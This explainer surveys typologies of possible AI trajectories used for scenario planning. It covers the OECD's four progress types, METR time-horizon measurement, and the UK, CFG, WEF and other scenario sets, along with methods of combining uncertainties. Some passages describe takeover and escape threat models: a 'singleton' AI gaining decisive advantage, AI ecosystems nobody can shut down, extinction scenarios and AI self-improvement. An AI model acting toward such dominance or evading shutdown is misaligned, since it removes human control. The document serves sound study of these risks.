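# Typologies of possible AI development trajectories for scenario analysis

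## What a typology of AI trajectories is

A typology of AI trajectories is a small set of contrasting types, each representing a way AI development could go over a period of years. Governments and companies build these typologies because they have to plan around AI without knowing how fast it will advance. They write a scenario for each type and assess how a given policy or investment would fare in it.

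The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published a typology of AI trajectories in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possibilities into four types. In Progress Stalls, the best systems of 2030 can do roughly what the best systems of 2025 could, and people still have to prompt them in detail and check their work. In Progress Slows, AI improves in small steps, and by 2030 it handles well-scoped tasks that would take a person hours or days. In Progress Continues, the rapid pace of recent years holds, and AI completes many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month. In Progress Accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities and can work towards broad strategic goals on its own. Based on evidence up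 to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues judged all four plausible and declined to assign probabilities.

### Trajectories, scenarios and forecasts

A trajectory is the course of AI development over a period, described by how chosen quantities change. Different trajectories can have the same endpoint. For example, AI could reach the same level of ability in 2030 by improving steadily, or by stalling until 2029 and then improving suddenly. A ministry that has to set its training budget in 2028 would have seen steady progress in the first case and none in the second.

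A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, including its institutions, decisions and events. Scenario researchers have never agreed on a much more precise definition. *An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) examined about 70 scenario studies, assumed that no correct definition exists, and used a very broad one. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) notes that the word covers both descriptions of a future state and accounts of how things develop.

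Several scenarios can share one trajectory. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five scenarios on three trajectories, in which the advance of AI capabilities has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. At least two of the scenarios therefore have the same pace of AI progress and differ in other respects, such as how widely people adopt AI or how far countries cooperate.

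A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability or a range of dates. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a conditional forecast in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) calculated that if the trend it measured continued, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person a month at some point between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the trend holds and mid-2031 passes without such a system, the calculation was wrong. A scenario can't be proved wrong in this way, because its writers never claimed that it would come true. The UK office's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* also made this distinction, describing scenarios as a way to explore uncertainty and stating that they were not predictions.

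### Types that sort and types that explain

The types in a typology differ on stated properties, called dimensions. The OECD's types differ mainly in the rate of progress. Other typologies combine two or more dimensions. For example, combining pace (fast or slow) with the number of leading developers (few or many) gives four types, one of which is fast progress with few leading developers.

People often use "taxonomy" and "typology" interchangeably. Social scientists who distinguish them base a taxonomy on observed cases, as biologists do when they group species, and a typology on concepts, so a type may have no real examples. The distinction matters for AI because there is only one actual course of AI development, and it is still unfolding, so a taxonomy of AI trajectories would contain a single, incomplete case. Analysts have to assume or infer the properties of all the others.

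Typologies also differ in purpose. *Putting Typologies to Work*, by the political scientists Collier, LaPorte and Seawright (2012), treats them as tools for forming concepts and for measurement. A descriptive typology is enough for those purposes. It lays out the dimensions, and the analyst sorts cases by them. In an explanatory typology, the dimensions are causes and the types are the outcomes they produce. For example, someone might propose that AI progress will be rapid if the supply of computing power keeps growing and researchers keep finding better algorithms, slow if only one of these conditions holds, and stalled if neither does. This typology is a causal theory, and slow progress in a period when both conditions held would be strong evidence against it.

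The OECD's typology is essentially descriptive. Hobbs and colleagues define each type by how far AI progresses, and discuss separately how the world might get there. They list several possible causes of a stall, including technical limits, a collapse in investment, public caution and government policy. An official who knew only that AI progress had stalled would therefore not know why, and a collapse in investment probably calls for a different response than a technical limit does.

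### Weber's ideal types

Real AI development is unlikely to match any of the four types exactly, but the types can still be useful. The German sociologist Max Weber explained how in his account of the "ideal type" in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904).

To make an ideal type, a scholar picks out certain features of a historical phenomenon, deliberately exaggerates them from a chosen point of view, and combines them into a construct without internal contradictions. Weber's example is the medieval "city economy". The historian builds it from traits that appear to different degrees in different cities, and in some not at all, rather than by averaging all the cities on record. The result is a coherent picture that no actual city ever matched. The historian can then use it to see how close a particular city's economy came to the type and where it departed from it. "Ideal"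 does not imply approval, and Weber remarks that there are ideal types of brothels as well as of religions.

An ideal type is a concept, so it cannot be true or false. Weber denied that it was a hypothesis, although he thought it helped scholars form hypotheses. Drysdale treats this separation of concept from judgment as pivotal to Weber's theory in *How are Social-Scientific Concepts Formed?*. Likewise, measurements could refute the hypothesis that AI progress has slowed since 2025, but they could not refute "Progress Slows", which is a concept.

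Weber also allowed for ideal types of whole sequences of development, and these are the closest to AI trajectories. His example was a shift from a handicraft economy to a capitalist one, deduced from a few conditions such as limited land and a growing population. If the construct is sound but actual history differed from it, the historian learns that medieval society was in some respects not a pure handicraft society, and can look for the other elements in it. But Weber thought that sequences carried a particular danger, because someone who constructs a good one is tempted to confuse it with the actual course of events.

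The OECD's four main types can be read as emphasizing the pace of AI progress and playing down its unevenness. In these types, Hobbs and colleagues assume that AI's abilities, from language to handling objects, keep advancing at roughly the same rates relative to one another as in recent years. They accept that real progress could be more uneven, and they cover those cases in separate variants.

Weber accentuated features of recorded history, so historians could check his claims about cities against the archives, whereas people who build types of future AI accentuate assumptions. In the OECD's stall type, for instance, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that take a human four hours. That is double the measured length of task that AI could manage when Hobbs and colleagues were writing. They assumed that progress would level off there, and they had no records against which to check that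 assumption. AI development is also unfinished, so an analyst can compare each type only with the course of AI up to today.

### Which questions a typology helps to answer

Börjeson and colleagues divide scenarios by what their user wants to know. Predictive scenarios are about what will happen, exploratory scenarios about what can happen, and normative scenarios about how to reach a target that someone has already set. Each kind has two varieties:

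| Kind | Varieties | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecasts of the likely course; "what-if" scenarios, which follow from a specified event | How long a software task will AI complete by the end of 2028? |
| Exploratory | External scenarios, about forces outside the user's control; strategic scenarios, about the user's own options | What might a health service face if AI progress stalled, or if it took off? |
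| Normative | Preserving scenarios, which reach the target by adjusting present arrangements; transforming scenarios, which need deeper change | What would have to happen for most workers to gain from AI by 2035? |

A typology of trajectories mainly serves exploratory scenarios. Its makers choose types that cover a range of possibilities, usually without favouring any of them. For most users, such as a health ministry, the resulting scenarios are external because these users do not set the pace of AI. This is less clear for a government that regulates or funds the leading developers, because its own choices could help produce a stall or a take-off.

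The same types can support the other kinds of question with some additions. An analyst who supposes that progress has stalled and asks what happens to demand for junior programmers is writing a what-if scenario within one type. Assigning probabilities to the four types turns the set into a forecast. A campaigner might use the types normatively, choosing one as the goal and working backwards to the steps that lead there.

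Authors use the same terms differently. Van Notten and colleagues apply "forecasting" to any scenario that runs forward from the present, with or without a claim about likelihood. They class both probable and preferable futures as normative. They also concede that one could call every scenario normative, since it reflects its developers' values and interests.

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

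To tell a slowdown from steady progress, an observer needs a quantity to track over time. Many writers on AI trajectories, including the OECD's, use the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and had each AI system attempt every task about eight times. For each system they then fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

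p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives a 50% chance of success, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a hypothetical system has h at two hours and β at 0.86, using natural logarithms. The formula gives it an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task, 64% for a one-hour task, 36% for a four-hour task and 20% for a ten-hour task. Its 50% horizon is two hours, but its 80% horizon is only 24 minutes. This gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A horizon is therefore close to meaningless without its success rate. This matters when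 reading the OECD paper, because its lists of task lengths use 50% and its chart of the four types uses 80%.

Growth in the horizon is usually given as a doubling time. If the horizon starts at H and doubles every d months, then after m months it is H × 2^(m/d). Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, gives four months. Over 28 months, a two-hour horizon would grow to 32 hours at the slower rate and to 256 hours (about a month and a half of full-time work) at the faster one, an eightfold difference.

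METR corrects several misreadings of the measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new systems. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the work, like a freelancer on the first day. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

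Increasing task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

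Measurements are less reliable for the longest tasks. METR's January 2026 task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the human times for all but five of them were estimates (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR came to regard any measurement above 16 hours on that set as unreliable, and the month-long tasks in Progress Continues are about ten times longer than that. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. When asked to design new tests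 of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

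## Choosing what the types describe and how they differ

The first of several choices in building a typology is which question the types should help to answer. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is about how governments could prevent an AI catastrophe, so its four types differ in how governments respond to AI. The types in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) differ in how far AI advances and how ready workers are for it. An employer deciding how much to spend on retraining would get little from Barnett and Scher's types.

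*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), considers a factor only if a change in it would alter a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what an international agreement should cover.

### The horizon date

The OECD and UK sets both stop at 2030, which is close enough for their makers to extend existing trends and for readers to soon compare each type with what happened. But a horizon this short can miss effects that arrive long after the technology itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites research on American factories, where productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after firms began to adopt electricity. If AI follows that pattern, a typology about productivity that stops after four years will describe much the same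 economy under every type. AI may well spread faster, since companies can deliver it over the internet. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

Some typologies don't specify when their scenarios would occur. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, considered the relatively distant future, and Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), gave no dates for their five worlds. Forecasters need a date, because without one nobody could establish that AI had fizzled, since a breakthrough might always come the following year. The Metaculus forecasting question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) therefore runs until the end of 2049.

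### End states and paths

A type can describe the end state AI reaches or the path it takes to get there. End states are easier to write, because each year added to a path adds details that may be wrong. But paths are more useful to people who have to make decisions along the way. CFG wrote its scenarios year by year, and some of them share an opening until a particular event separates them.

In CFG's Plateau scenario, for example, AI developers run short of good training data and investors lose patience. In 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with five times the computing power used for any public model. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, AI stocks crash, and people keep using cheap, modest tools. In the other, the model works, and a rival company soon releases a comparable one for anyone to download. Outsiders strip out its safeguards, and a wave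 of ransomware attacks follows. AI hasn't really plateaued in this second ending, so the scenario's name describes its start better than this outcome.

Barnett and Scher treat their types more like stages. In their account, the world could go from light regulation to a US government project and then to an international halt. The trajectory is the whole sequence, and the world can move from one type to another every few years.

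### Capability or society

In a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues distinguish three things a forecast might be about: the first appearance of an AI ability, its arrival in widely used products, and its measurable effects on the economy, security or politics. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The same distinction applies to types. A dangerous ability can do harm before many people use it, so security officials need types that describe capability. Officials in charge of schools or labour markets can often wait for economic effects to appear.

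The OECD's types describe only AI capability, which Hobbs and colleagues score on nine indicators, from language to robotic intelligence. Each ministry can then work out the consequences in its own field. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, shows one way to do this for the economy, using a model that calculates how a given path of AI capability would affect growth, wages and employment. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

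An economist who doubts these results can keep the capability paths and replace the model. A type such as "rapid progress with mass unemployment" is harder to adapt, because a reader who accepts the progress but not the unemployment has to discard or rebuild it. The argument for including society is that most users learn very little from capability alone. A mayor, for example, can't do much with the information that AI will complete month-long software tasks.

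### Whether to include policy

*AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out any intervention by the UK government, so officials can add a policy of their own and see what changes. It includes other countries' policies because Britain does not control them. But every scenario then shows Britain doing nothing new about AI for years, which is unlikely, so the set is probably too pessimistic. The report acknowledges that the right intervention could produce better futures.

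Barnett and Scher do the opposite and define their types by policy. This suits a reader in the US government, whose choices help set the pace of AI. But defining types as policy options encourages ranking them, and Barnett and Scher do so by rating each type for four dangers: loss of control over AI, misuse, war, and the permanent entrenchment of a bad regime. Their preferred type, an international halt, gets "low" for the first three and "mid" for the last, while each of the others gets at least one "high". These ratings are their judgments, and a reader who thinks AI is easier to control would rate the types differently.

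CFG's scenarios mostly describe conditions that a European policymaker would have to respond to, but they include one major policy as a factor: a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, to restrict the most advanced AI.

### Ways of separating the types

The simplest design crosses two dimensions. Zee News' *AI could reshape jobs globally by 2030, asserts WEF white paper* describes four World Economic Forum scenarios that cross AI advancement with workforce readiness. Rapid advances lead to Supercharged Progress if new occupations flourish, and to The Age of Displacement if automation outpaces retraining. Slower or more uneven advances lead to a Co-Pilot Economy, in which AI mainly assists people, or to Stalled Progress, in which skills are scarce and inequality widens.

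CFG uses a similar grid as a simplified map of its scenarios. One axis runs from gradual progress to fast progress, in which AI automates AI research and becomes fully autonomous. The other runs from centralised development, with a single dominant developer, to decentralised development, with several competing ones. The grid has only four boxes, but CFG has five scenarios with two endings each, which it built from nine factors. It started with 25 factors and dropped those that seemed to be mainly causes of the others, such as a global recession, or mainly results, such as job losses. It then treated each remaining factor as a yes-or-no question, which allows 2⁹ = 512 combinations, discarded many of these, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

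Takahashi separated the types by which constraints might limit AI, assuming that someone will eventually build any technology that physics allows and that pays for itself. Six constraints could still matter: on AI's autonomy, on its ability to redesign itself, on energy efficiency, on renewing its own hardware, on gaining an advantage over rivals, and on acting quickly across long distances. If people cannot build AI that works without human instructions, the result is the "upper-bound" scenario, in which AI stays below human level. If they can, but AI stops improving before any one system can dominate, many interdependent AI agents form an "ecosystem" that, like the internet, nobody can shut down. In the "multipolar" scenario, one system could in principle dominate, but treaties or other political factors prevent it. If a single AI overcomes all six constraints, it becomes a "singleton",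 with a decisive advantage over everyone else. Takahashi took the singleton and multipolar scenarios from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

This design lets analysts examine each constraint separately. For example, Takahashi compares the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, with the roughly 10⁻¹⁷ joules that a modern computer uses to switch a bit. That leaves room for improvement by a factor of several thousand. Physics therefore does not seem to rule out an affordable computer that matches the brain, although going far beyond the brain on conventional chips would take a great deal of energy.

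The constraint on gaining an advantage looks more serious. Many problems become exponentially harder as they grow, so an AI with ten times its rivals' computing power might predict events only slightly better than they do. It would need an overwhelming lead to be sure of dominating them. Takahashi adds that an AI could also come to dominate if it gained a temporary lead by chance and made it permanent before the others caught up. Because the constraints are causes, the typology is close to an explanatory one.

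Three yes-or-no questions can produce fewer than eight types if they are arranged as a tree. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak first ask whether AI "runs out of steam". If it does, the world is AI-Fizzle and the questions end. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form, and then whether things go well for people. A world with a recognisable civilisation is Futurama if things go well and AI-Dystopia if they don't. In the other two worlds, AI no longer needs humans in order to develop, and it either gives them a utopia (Singularia) or causes their extinction (Paperclipalypse). This makes five types, because Aaronson and Barak did not divide AI-Fizzle into good and bad versions.

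Aaronson and Barak modelled their five worlds on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, who described five possible answers to some central questions about the difficulty of computation. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures that exclude one another, so we have always lived in exactly one of them. Aaronson and Barak accept that this isn't true of their worlds, since the future could be a mixture of them or move from one to another.

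Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, separate their types by government response:

- **Light-Touch:** private companies develop AI with little interference, roughly as they did in 2025.
- **US National Project:** the US government races to build superintelligence and to gain control over AI development worldwide.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** great powers keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.
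- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them.

In this design, the pace of AI progress depends on policy, because governments hold progress back in the last two types but not in the first two. The definitions also help show where a type might break down. For example, Threat of Sabotage works only if AI projects are secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt them.

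Writers who expect AI to surpass people have also sorted trajectories by what happens in that final stage. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence by duration. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, classifies it by mechanism. In the first type, AI improves only AI software. In the second it also designs better chips, and in the third it also takes over chip production. Mechanism is probably more useful than duration to a government that wants some warning, because software improvements could happen unseen inside a company's existing data centres, whereas a rapid expansion of chip production would require factories.

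### How far the makers agree

| Typology | What the types differ in | Number of types | What counts as a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Pace of capability progress | 4 | Progress from the level of 2025 to a stated level in 2030 |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK) | Six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and global cooperation | 5 | One of three rates of capability progress to 2030 |
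| CFG | Pace; concentration of development | 5, with 10 endings | A year-by-year story that splits in two |
| World Economic Forum | AI advancement; workforce readiness | 4 | Two trends that interact until 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues | Pace of AI; how disruptive it is | 3 | Growth in the share of work that AI does, 2026 to 2030 |
| Takahashi | Which constraints hold | 4 | A route through the branch points |
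| Aaronson and Barak | Whether AI fizzles, whether civilisation continues, whether the result is good | 5 | None, though one world can turn into another |
| Barnett and Scher | Government response | 4 | A succession of policies |
| Bostrom | Duration of take-off | 3 | The passage from human level to superintelligence |
| Forethought | Which parts of AI development AI improves | 3 | A feedback loop that speeds up progress |

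Almost every set accounts in some way for how fast or how far AI advances. The first five include pace as an explicit dimension. Takahashi, like Aaronson and Barak, asks instead whether AI will hit a ceiling, and the policies in Barnett and Scher speed up or slow down AI progress.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the makers are not all independent. CFG's list of contributors includes Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who worked on the OECD paper, and Tom Davidson of Forethought. CFG also took encouragement from the UK's earlier scenarios, which used a similar method and appeared while CFG's project was under way. The OECD consulted an expert from the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped produce the 2026 UK set. Still, they all have a good reason to include pace, because almost any plan that involves AI depends on what AI will be able to do.

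Typology makers agree much less about which dimension to pair with pace, and their choice usually follows from the question they are studying. The World Economic Forum, writing about jobs, chose workforce readiness. CFG, worried about who would hold power, chose the concentration of developers. Korinek and colleagues, studying unemployment, used disruptiveness as their second input. A health service adapting one of these typologies might do better to keep pace and choose its own second dimension, perhaps how readily doctors and patients accept AI.

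Similar names can also refer to different things. The OECD's Progress Stalls describes AI abilities that stop improving. The Forum's Stalled Progress includes skills shortages and rising inequality, and AI abilities might still be improving slowly. The world could therefore match one scenario and not the other.

### How a choice of dimensions can fail

Two dimensions may be so closely related that one adds little to the other. CFG's researchers rejected every combination in which the US and China enter an all-out AI race but AI has not automated AI research, because they thought governments would not give AI such priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. If they were right, the race can occur only in worlds with fast progress. Two of CFG's nine factors also overlap almost by definition: whether a single developer leads all others by at least a year, and whether the leading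 American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. An American developer that was a year ahead of all others would also be a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. In response to peer reviewers, the UK team dealt with a similar overlap by moving constraints on AI development, such as shortages of computing power, into the capability dimension.

The usual sign of a problem is that some combinations never get a plausible story. But a combination may lack one only because the typology's makers could not imagine it. CFG revised an ending of its Take-off scenario to include many developers around the world after Chinese companies such as DeepSeek had released competitive models for anyone to download.

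It can also be hard to tell a dimension from an outcome. CFG dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI is, which its other factors already covered. But the UK team made job losses a separate uncertainty in 2026, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to employment. Job loss should be its own dimension if the same AI, used just as widely, could realistically destroy many jobs in one world and few in another. The UK team assumes that it could. In two of its scenarios, AI reaches the same broad level of ability and people use it heavily, but in one the labour market adapts and in the other many workers lose their jobs. If the level of job loss always followed from the other values, setting it separately would create combinations that could never occur.

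Sets that concentrate on extremes often leave out the middle. One reader of *Five Worlds of AI* wanted it to include a world that changes dramatically in both good and bad ways, so that people can't agree whether it is better or worse. The physicist John Preskill asked where to find the world in which we all become cyborgs. Aaronson replied that it could belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on what one thinks of life as a cyborg. CFG's grid has a similar gap. Its Big AI scenario is about a few dominant companies, which is neither a single dominant developer nor an open field. *AI Scenarios 2030* expects a few large companies to go on dominating advanced AI until 2030, so the most likely arrangement falls between the ends of the axis. Yes-or-no factors also lose intermediate cases. CFG counts AI research as automated once AI could make the whole process at least three times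 as fast, so a world with a 2.9-fold speed-up is in the same category as a world with none.

Finally, a scenario's name may include a value judgment. Futurama and AI-Dystopia have similar technical assumptions, and Aaronson and Barak note that different people could apply the two names to the same future. This makes it harder to assign probabilities to them. At one point Metaculus, with 245 forecasters, showed 29.9% for Futurama and 26.3% for AI-Dystopia. The combined 56% is a forecast about technology and society, but the split depends partly on how the person judging the question in 2050 feels about surveillance, inequality and wealth.

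A vivid name can also make a type seem narrower than intended. "Paperclipalypse" alludes to an AI that destroys humanity to make as many paperclips as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of shutting down advanced AI development, objected that an AI with thousands of desires could be just as deadly if none of them involved keeping people alive. Barak answered that the post used the single goal only as the standard illustration. A plain label such as "AI causes human extinction" would have avoided the misunderstanding, but it would have been less memorable.

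## Building types by combining several uncertainties

CFG's nine yes-or-no factors allowed 512 combinations, and a tenth factor would have doubled the total. These are too many to write up or read as scenarios, so analysts who combine several uncertainties need a way to set out all the combinations and then discard most of them.

### The possibility space

In *Some Remarks on the Typological Procedures in Social Research* (1937), the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld treated each attribute as an axis, so that every combination of values has its own place in an "attribute space". Allen Barton called it "property space" in a 1955 essay. For AI trajectories, "possibility space" is a better name, because almost all the combinations are possible futures rather than recorded cases.

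Lazarsfeld also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an existing list of types and reconstructing the space they could have come from. This procedure, which he called substruction, reveals any combinations the list leaves out.

Analysts can reduce the number of combinations in several ways. Suppose an education ministry describes the future of AI by the pace of progress (stalled, steady or fast), the number of leading developers (one or several), and price competition among them (fierce or weak). This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Three are impossible because a single leading developer cannot face fierce competition from other leading developers, which leaves nine. If the ministry decides that its plans for school exams would be the same in all three remaining stalled combinations, it can merge them into one, leaving seven. It might then keep the four that would test its plans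 hardest and drop the other three, even though they could happen.

Only the first of these cuts would be the same for everyone. A competition regulator, for example, would not merge the stalled combinations, because it cares about who leads the industry.

The political scientist Colin Elman, in *Explanatory Typologies in Qualitative Studies of International Politics* (2005), distinguishes five ways to compress a typology:

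- **Rescaling** replaces a fine scale with a coarser one, such as high and low.
- **Indexing** adds several dimensions together into one score.
- **Logical compression** removes combinations that cannot occur.
- **Empirical compression** removes combinations with no known cases.
- **Pragmatic compression** merges neighbouring combinations when the difference between them doesn't matter for the purpose.

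Each method has a drawback. Indexing, for example, can give the same total to a world with powerful AI that few people use and a world with weak AI that everyone uses. Empirical compression works for wars or revolutions, where there are many cases, but it would reduce a typology of AI trajectories to the one that is happening.

### Judging pairs instead of whole futures

The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed general morphological analysis to deal with spaces of possibilities too large to inspect. He used it for problems ranging from classifying astronomical objects to designing aircraft engines. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, treats an ordinary typology as a small morphological model, usually with two dimensions.

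Analysts choose the dimensions and list the possible values of each. They then judge whether each pair of values could hold together, and discard every combination that contains a pair that couldn't. Ritchey reports that this consistency check typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations.

The method is practical because pairs multiply much more slowly than combinations. With N dimensions of v values each, the numbers are:

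combinations = v^N

pairs of values = ½N(N − 1) × v²

The term ½N(N − 1) is the number of ways to choose two dimensions, and each choice gives v × v pairs of values. With four values per dimension, going from five dimensions to nine raises the number of combinations from 1,024 to 262,144, but the number of pairs only from 160 to 576.

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, marks each pair as a good fit, borderline, or impossible. Working through the pairs often shows that participants understand a term differently or that a definition is too vague to judge, which is why Ritchey calls the check a "garbage detector". If two neighbouring values always get the same marks, the scale is too fine and the analysts can merge them.

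### From 27 uncertainties to five UK scenarios

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes how the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined morphological analysis with expert workshops in 2023. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed to the workshops and reviews. The team began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use, and global cooperation.

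The team defined two extreme outcomes for 2030 for each of the five uncertainties. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and responds to requests under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) acts without human input, improves itself and can set its own goals. Access ranges from control by large technology companies to an open market with start-ups and freely available models.

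Five axes with two ends each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The axes form ten pairs, each with four pairs of values, so the experts had 40 pairs of values to judge. After the check, 13 combinations remained, and the experts voted to choose the final five.

Judging pairs saved no labour here, because there were more pairs than combinations. The experts could have judged each of the 32 futures as a whole. However, judging pairs lets analysts give a reason for each exclusion, which other people can then dispute. Ritchey insists that analysts write these reasons down during the check, because they soon forget them. But GO-Science's account of its method lists neither the excluded pairs nor the reasons.

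Ruling out one pair of values removes a quarter of the 32 combinations, because the pair fixes two axes and leaves the other three free, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. Exclusions can overlap, so later ones may remove fewer. For example, call the axes A to E, and suppose the experts rule out the high ends of A and B together, then those of B and C, C and D, and D and E. The number of combinations falls from 32 to 24, then 20, 16 and 13. As few as four judgments could therefore have produced the UK shortlist.

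The largest reduction came earlier, when GO-Science grouped the 27 original uncertainties into five clusters. With just two outcomes each, 27 uncertainties would give 2²⁷ combinations, or about 134 million. Five clusters with two outcomes each give 32, on the assumption that the uncertainties within a cluster vary together. "Controlled access", for instance, includes ownership by large companies, high computing requirements, and a limited supply of chips and data. The 32 combinations therefore exclude a future in which a few companies control AI even though computing is cheap. GO-Science admitted that the two-way split was unrealistic but needed it to keep the number of combinations manageable, and restored detail when writing the narratives.

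With finer scales, excluding one pair of scores removes a smaller share of the possible combinations. The updated *AI Scenarios 2030* scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations and 15 × 25 = 375 pairs of scores. Excluding one pair removes 625 combinations, or 4% of the total. At two minutes per judgment, a panel could judge all the pairs in twelve and a half hours, while judging every combination would take about thirteen working weeks.

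### Impossible and implausible

A combination can be marked "impossible" for several reasons. Ritchey distinguishes between logical contradictions, conflicts with what we know about the world, and conflicts with what people think is right or sensible.

In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, building them only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter, and no future discovery could reconcile the two. In a study of disaster planning in Japan, the group ruled out preventing earthquakes because it isn't possible with present technology. Swedish fire chiefs marked specialised equipment as incompatible with only basic training. A rescue service could have both, but the chiefs thought it was bad policy to buy expensive equipment for people who couldn't use it.

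None of the 40 pairs in the UK exercise seems to be a contradiction in terms. The experts removed combinations that were "particularly implausible or incoherent", and GO-Science counted a scenario as plausible if the people it consulted generally felt that it could happen. The 19 missing combinations therefore mostly show what a group of experts found hard to believe in 2023. That is useful to know, but it is much weaker than showing that the combinations can't occur.

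Wrongly excluding a pair of outcomes removes every future that contains it. For example, *AI Scenarios 2030* says that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could keep use low even if AI is highly capable, although it generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption. Someone might still exclude high capability with low use because people tend to adopt technology that works. If the 2023 experts had done so, they would have lost all eight futures with that pair, which differ in whether the AI is open or controlled, whether it is safe, and whether countries cooperate. They would probably also have lost Unpredictable Advanced AI, one of the final five scenarios, which scores 5 for capability and only 2 for use.

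Keeping an impossible pair is a less serious mistake than excluding a possible one, because the experts can still reject the resulting combinations later. Each exclusion also adds to the risk of error. If a panel makes four exclusions and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about 34%. This is a good reason to use the borderline mark freely and to exclude a pair only when nobody on the panel can describe how it might happen.

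Panels can also exclude a pair for a reason that depends on a third factor. Suppose they reject the pairing of high capability with high safety because they expect countries racing to build powerful AI to neglect precautions. This removes eight futures, but in four of them global cooperation is high and there may be no such race, so the objection applies only to the other four. Ritchey warns that newcomers easily make this mistake, and tells groups to ask whether each pair of dimensions constrain each other directly. But checking only pairs cannot exclude three values that are impossible together if any two of them are compatible. Someone has to find those by reading each surviving combination as a whole.

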